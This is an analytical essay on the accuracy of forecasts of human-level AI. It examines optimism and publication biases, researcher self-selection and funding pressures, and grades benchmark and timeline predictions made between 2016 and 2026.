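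GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans, who estimated when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2026, while AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given 2061. But the public expected a worse outcome, averaging −0.17 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), against 0.08 for the researchers. If hope were the main reason for early predictions, the researchers should have given the earlier date. Some of the gap may be because the researchers were asked about a harder target, machines better than people at every task. The comparison also can't show whether the more hopeful people within either group expected AI sooner.

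A much larger survey gives a mixed result. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. They also gave a higher median chance of an "extremely good" outcome, at 15% compared with 10% among those who had studied in North America. That fits wishful thinking, but their median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, twice the North American figure. They may have expected AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. The anonymised answers are online, so anyone could run the person-by-person test.

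Two other surveys come close to testing for optimism bias, but neither does. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, sorted 1,026 Swedes into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics by whether they expected five effects of AI, such as medical breakthroughs and mass unemployment. They left the question about human-level AI out of the sorting because they considered it neither good nor bad. The three groups' answers to it could therefore have been compared fairly, but the main analysis instead examines how education, sex, age and knowledge of AI predict group membership. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) relates experts' beliefs about safety to the dates when they would prefer AGI to arrive, which can differ from the dates when they expect it.

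The surveys and group comparisons offer little support for the popular claim that AI forecasters believe what they want to believe. The one sharp contrast, between the American public and the researchers, is evidence against it. The claim could still be true of a small group with strong hopes, like the one Maes described.

### Who speaks

There is better evidence that publication favored optimistic predictions. The six early public predictions in the MIRI collection, all for less than 30 years ahead, are a large part of why people think the early field was wildly optimistic. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports 67 respondents and AI Impacts reports 63. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and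 42% in more than 50 years.

The six public forecasters do not look like a random draw from this group. Even if everyone who answered "20 to 50 years" meant less than 30, only 59% of the respondents would have predicted AI within 30 years, and six people picked at random would all have done so about 4% of the time. If some of those who gave that answer meant 30 years or more, as is likely, the chance is smaller.

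Some of the difference may reflect a change of mind, because five of the public predictions date from before 1971 and the survey came after several disappointments. But the survey undermines the idea that the whole field once expected AI within a generation. AI Impacts puts the survey's median prediction at 50 years, longer than the 20 to 40 years common in recent surveys. That figure is rough, since respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary researchers in 1972 were more optimistic than their successors.

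AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests reasons besides the doubters' weaker motive to write why early predictions are published more often. People tend to publish what they think will surprise others. Also, suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may leave it out. Someone collecting predictions would then find only the early half.

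Collectors of predictions can also create the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The MIRI collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but nothing for Kapor, although Kapor had bet that no computer would pass by then.

Surveys avoid much of the bias in public statements. Respondents usually decide to take part before they see the question, they answer anonymously, and they don't need an exciting view to justify spending a few minutes answering. AI Impacts therefore compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys had median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements. One had a median date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts described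 the difference as "on the order of a decade" on one page and as less than a decade on another.

This is a rough estimate. Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements, so some people appear in both of the groups being compared. The method could also understate the gap, because surveys often ask for the date by which AI is as likely as not to exist, while someone who writes that AI will exist by 2060 may privately put that date at 2040. Still, a shift of up to a decade is small compared with errors like Simon's. Publication explains why the record looks more optimistic than the profession was, but not why the profession's most optimistic members were so wrong.

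### Who enters the field

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives medians for predictions made since 2000 in the MIRI collection, and these also show AGI researchers' preference for early dates.

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The gap people argue about is the 18-year one between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, noted that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The planning fallacy would explain such a gap, because AGI researchers are estimating their own project, but two other explanations fit it just as well.

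Self-selection can make AGI researchers' predictions earlier than other people's even if nobody is biased. Imagine five equally well-informed students whose best guesses for human-level AI are 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070. Their guesses differ only because the question is hard. The two with the earliest dates go into AGI because it looks achievable within their careers, and the other three choose something else. The AGI researchers' average date is now 2035 and the others' is 2060, a gap of 25 years, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of only the AGI researchers would give an average 15 years earlier than the average for all five.

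The other explanation is that AGI researchers know more. If human-level AI is close, the people working on it might see the signs first, followed by other AI researchers and then the public. In that case, their early dates deserve extra weight, whereas self-selection and the planning fallacy are reasons to discount them.

Grace considered whether the shapes of the two groups' distributions could separate these explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten everyone's predicted wait by the same fraction. Self-selection should make the AGI researchers' predictions resemble the earliest predictions among AI researchers. Better information might narrow the range of dates or rule some out. All of these would give similar curves, and all roughly fitted the data, so she drew no conclusion. A study that followed the same people over time would separate the explanations better. Under self-selection,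 people would predict early dates before they joined the field, while under the planning fallacy their predictions should become earlier after they joined.

The planning fallacy does not easily explain the futurists' forecasts. Their median date was about the same as the AGI researchers', yet most futurists are not building anything. This is a hint at most, because there were only six futurists, and Grace suspected that the colleague who sorted the forecasters may have classed people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology.

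AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that self-selection probably makes expert predictions too early "by roughly decades". Sarma and colleagues still listed the page among their references in 2026. The direction of the bias is plausible, since people's expectations probably affect the careers they choose. Its size is much less certain, because AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as the most that selection could account for and says that expertise is hard to rule out as a cause. "Up to two decades" would be a fairer summary of the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

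The 2023 survey gives another reason for caution about the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which they would give AI a 50% chance, and the other half for the chance they would give to particular years. The first wording put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two groups. Place of study made an even larger difference in the 2016 survey. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Planning fallacy and inside information seem unlikely to explain a 44-year gap between people who publish at the same conferences.

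By contrast, neither time spent in the field nor the number of citations a respondent had received made a significant difference to the dates respondents gave in 2023. Some trend might have appeared if experience steadily gave AI researchers better information about the date or made them steadily more attached to the project. However, the subgroups had only 36 to 65 members each, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

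### Money and attention

A researcher might also give an early date to attract funding. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, described this pressure to *Fortune* in 1982, in an interview that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that when funding had been hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that the new fad for AI would raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment again. This is good evidence that the pressure existed, because Winston was describing his own profession and had nothing to gain by saying so. It is weaker evidence about what researchers believed, since people can exaggerate to a funder while privately expecting a later date.

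In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that a project is easier to fund if its goal seems close. Taylor pointed to Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later promised his Human Brain Project more than a billion euros. Fear of rivals also makes projects easier to fund. Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982 to build intelligent computers, spent about $400 million and fell far short of its aims, but it helped other governments justify their own programmes. Taylor also thought that the field punished its critics, from Dreyfus onwards, by attacking their manners or their lack of an alternative instead of answering their arguments.

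The replies were mostly about whether incentives favour early or late dates. Several people thought one could write an equally convincing essay about pressure towards late dates. Researchers who remembered the AI winters feared losing money and credibility after another round of hype, and prominent ones, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, were telling the public at the time that human-level AI was far off. A laboratory can also raise plenty of money by promising useful narrow products, without mentioning AGI. Another critic pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. The answer was that nonprofits and universities also gain when people think a new technology is important and dangerous, because more people want their advice.

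Taylor showed that a motive exists but did not measure its effect. If researchers exaggerated in public but answered anonymous surveys honestly, comparing the two would give a rough limit of about a decade for exaggeration and all other publication effects combined. That limit doesn't apply to people who have come to believe their own exaggerated claims, since they would give the same date in both places. A person with a motive can also be right. Six years after the exchange, one participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been correct that others underrated it.

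### How AI can always be 20 years away

Predicting AI in "20 years" decade after decade is not necessarily a mistake, though all these explanations assume it is. Someone who believes in a constant yearly chance of AI will always give the same median wait. A yearly chance of 3.4% gives a median wait of 20 years, because the chance of 20 years passing without AI is then 0.966^20, or almost exactly one half.

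A radioactive atom that has survived for one half-life is no closer to decaying than a new one. Someone who thought AI depended on a rare insight, which could come to anyone at any time, might reasonably think of AI's arrival in the same way.

But under this model, the 3.4% figure becomes less plausible as more years pass without human-level AI. At that rate, the chance of 20 years passing without it is about one half, so the chance of 60 years is about one in eight. The field turned 60 in 2016 without human-level AI. A one-in-eight outcome is not rare enough to refute the 3.4% figure, but it does favour a lower one. If the yearly chance were 1%, 60 years without AI would have a probability of about 55%, more than four times as high.

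Someone who was unsure between these two figures should therefore have changed their answer over time. Suppose that in 1956 they thought 3.4% and 1% equally likely. Their median wait would have been about 35 years. After 60 years without AI, they should have favoured the lower figure by more than four to one, and their median wait should have grown to about 54 years. A forecaster who kept saying "20 years" would have needed either complete confidence in 3.4% or signs of progress that offset the failures, such as faster computers or programs with new abilities.

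## Forecasts made since 2016 whose results are known

Predictions of human-level AI can take decades to check, but forecasts of specific skills, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, can be checked within a few years. Several groups have collected such short-range forecasts since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to show that forecasters mostly no longer expect too much too soon. Since about 2022, the larger errors have come from expecting progress later than it arrived, although some well-known public promises still set dates that were too early.

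### The researcher surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The essayist Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the median forecasts, the years by which the group gave success a 50% chance, he counted six that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did. They had also expected it to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, which it still couldn't do.

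Alexander admitted that the grading was subjective, and the count is less exact than it looks. His table lists five tasks that were overdue and two that AI managed a year late, so at least seven forecasts were too early. Still, others were too late, and most of the errors were only a few years, far smaller than Simon's.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly new respondents, who did much worse. When Alexander graded their forecasts, he counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all before the median date. AI had reached three of these before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers did not expect one good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Some may have misread the question, since few people expect a survey to ask about something that has already happened. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey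 closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Some of this one-sidedness was unavoidable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the only forecasts that could have been proved wrong by 2023 were those that were too late. Stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their odds had been sound, that should have happened with at most about three of the 32 tasks. However, one program accounted for five of the nine milestones, so the nine results were not independent.

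Alexander suspected that many respondents had picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. The typical milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. It would have stayed the same if respondents had a settled view of the date, and moved by six years if they always gave the same number of years. Picking a number that sounded reasonable did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 many tasks that sounded five or ten years away were only months away. The shift could also be justified, because researchers who had seen some tasks take longer than expected had reason to push their dates back.

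The median date for human-level AI hardly moved between these two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. That median moved 13 years earlier in a single year, but over the same year the dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues also asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. The 2047 date is therefore a weak guide to what researchers would say if they thought the question through.

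The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 respondents did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal until 2066, and the 2022 respondents did not expect it until 2037. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. That was less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median date.

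### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, did worse on AI than AI researchers, even though the researchers have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The institute gathered 169 participants between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

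Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
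| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four mistakes are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. Across all the questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

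The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Anyone who attributes early predicted dates for AI to a general human optimism about technology has to explain why the same people were too hopeful about carbon capture and too cautious about AI.

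### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. The research group Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
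|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

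The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exact, though the jump in mathematics was smaller than the table suggests because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% at around the time of the survey. The clearest miss on a benchmark was in cybersecurity. Some forecasters had thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, and others had not extended the existing trend.

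The revenue forecast was much further off. The forecasters started from an out-of-date figure, but even with the true one and the upper end of the growth rates many of them mentioned, they would have reached only about $19 billion. They also overestimated public concern. The median forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

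Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, came third of the 421. In January 2026 she made new forecasts, including one for AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

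In August, Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given five tasks an 80% chance of being something AI could do by the end of the year, and five harder ones a 20% chance. Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It had also finished a Pokémon game and could probably make a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved, but only "in spirit", because AI had proved new results but might not have been able to write them up well. AI was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

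Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her tally supports this only weakly. Her odds implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had managed about three and one. With four and a half months left, her forecasts look slightly cautious, but they could still turn out to be about right.

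### Dates that came too early

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI progress in more detail than most forecasts, from mid-2025 to superhuman systems in 2027, and included enough numbers for its authors to check. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for such systems, but their median dates were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date they expected.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that the measurable changes in 2025 had happened at roughly 65% of the speed forecast in its scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The 65% is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. By August 2026, according to Todd, the group's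 estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

If progress runs at 65% of the expected speed, something predicted for two years ahead takes about three. Buehler and colleagues found over-optimism of about the same size in thesis students.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists predictions whose dates have passed. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor marked mostly false. Musk then said that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure", making the end of 2026 the final deadline. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor judged this false too, in any sense that matters, by September of that year.

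Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor checked had overestimated AI, whereas the tournament and the surveys suggest that forecasters underestimated it. Taylor cautioned that a selection effect had influenced the result. Todd thought company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Allowing for that delay would make Amodei's forecast easier to defend than Musk's.

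### Long-range dates now falling due

The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected in 2012 had a median date of 2030. An expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 put the date much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the panellists when most of them would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system had to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

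The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't would move their even-odds date to around 2057, if one treats the median answers as a single person's beliefs.

The panel's short-range answers give some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late for AGI. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. But AGI is far broader than software, so fast progress on one software test isn't enough to show that the 2050 forecast is wrong.

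By late 2026 other forecasters had moved much closer. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

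The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large effect by November. But outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The AI Futures Project also extended several simpler trends, which gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar changes of mind by other forecasters and the objections of many sceptics.

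Some recent forecasts also differ from the old pattern in which AI stayed 20 years away. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was probably three to five years off, or 2028 to 2030. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2026 he expected it in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, so his predicted date had stayed roughly the same. His DeepMind colleague Shane Legg wrote in 2025 that there was "now" a 50% chance of AGI within three years, which also suggests a fixed date getting nearer. These dates may be wrong, but because they are not receding, it will be possible to check them within a few years.

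### From benchmarks to dates

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores did not necessarily predict human-level AI too late. That follows only if benchmark scores measure how close human-level AI is, and people who agree about the scores can disagree about that. Two forecasters might both expect AI to master a mathematics test by next year, but one might think that little else is needed for human-level AI, while the other thinks that running a laboratory or a business takes abilities that no test yet covers.

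In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's dates. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to participants' views on threats to humanity by 2100.

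Benchmarks also favour tasks with a clear right answer, which suit AI training because a computer can check the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest measurements, includes some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same measurements show coding ability still growing exponentially, so a forecaster who looked only at coding could easily predict too early a date.

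Wider economic measures are also inconclusive. Revenue from AI has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which suggests that customers find it useful outside tests. But as Todd notes, there had been no large effect on employment or national output by October 2026. The tournament's next set of questions is a more direct test of predicted dates for human-level AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
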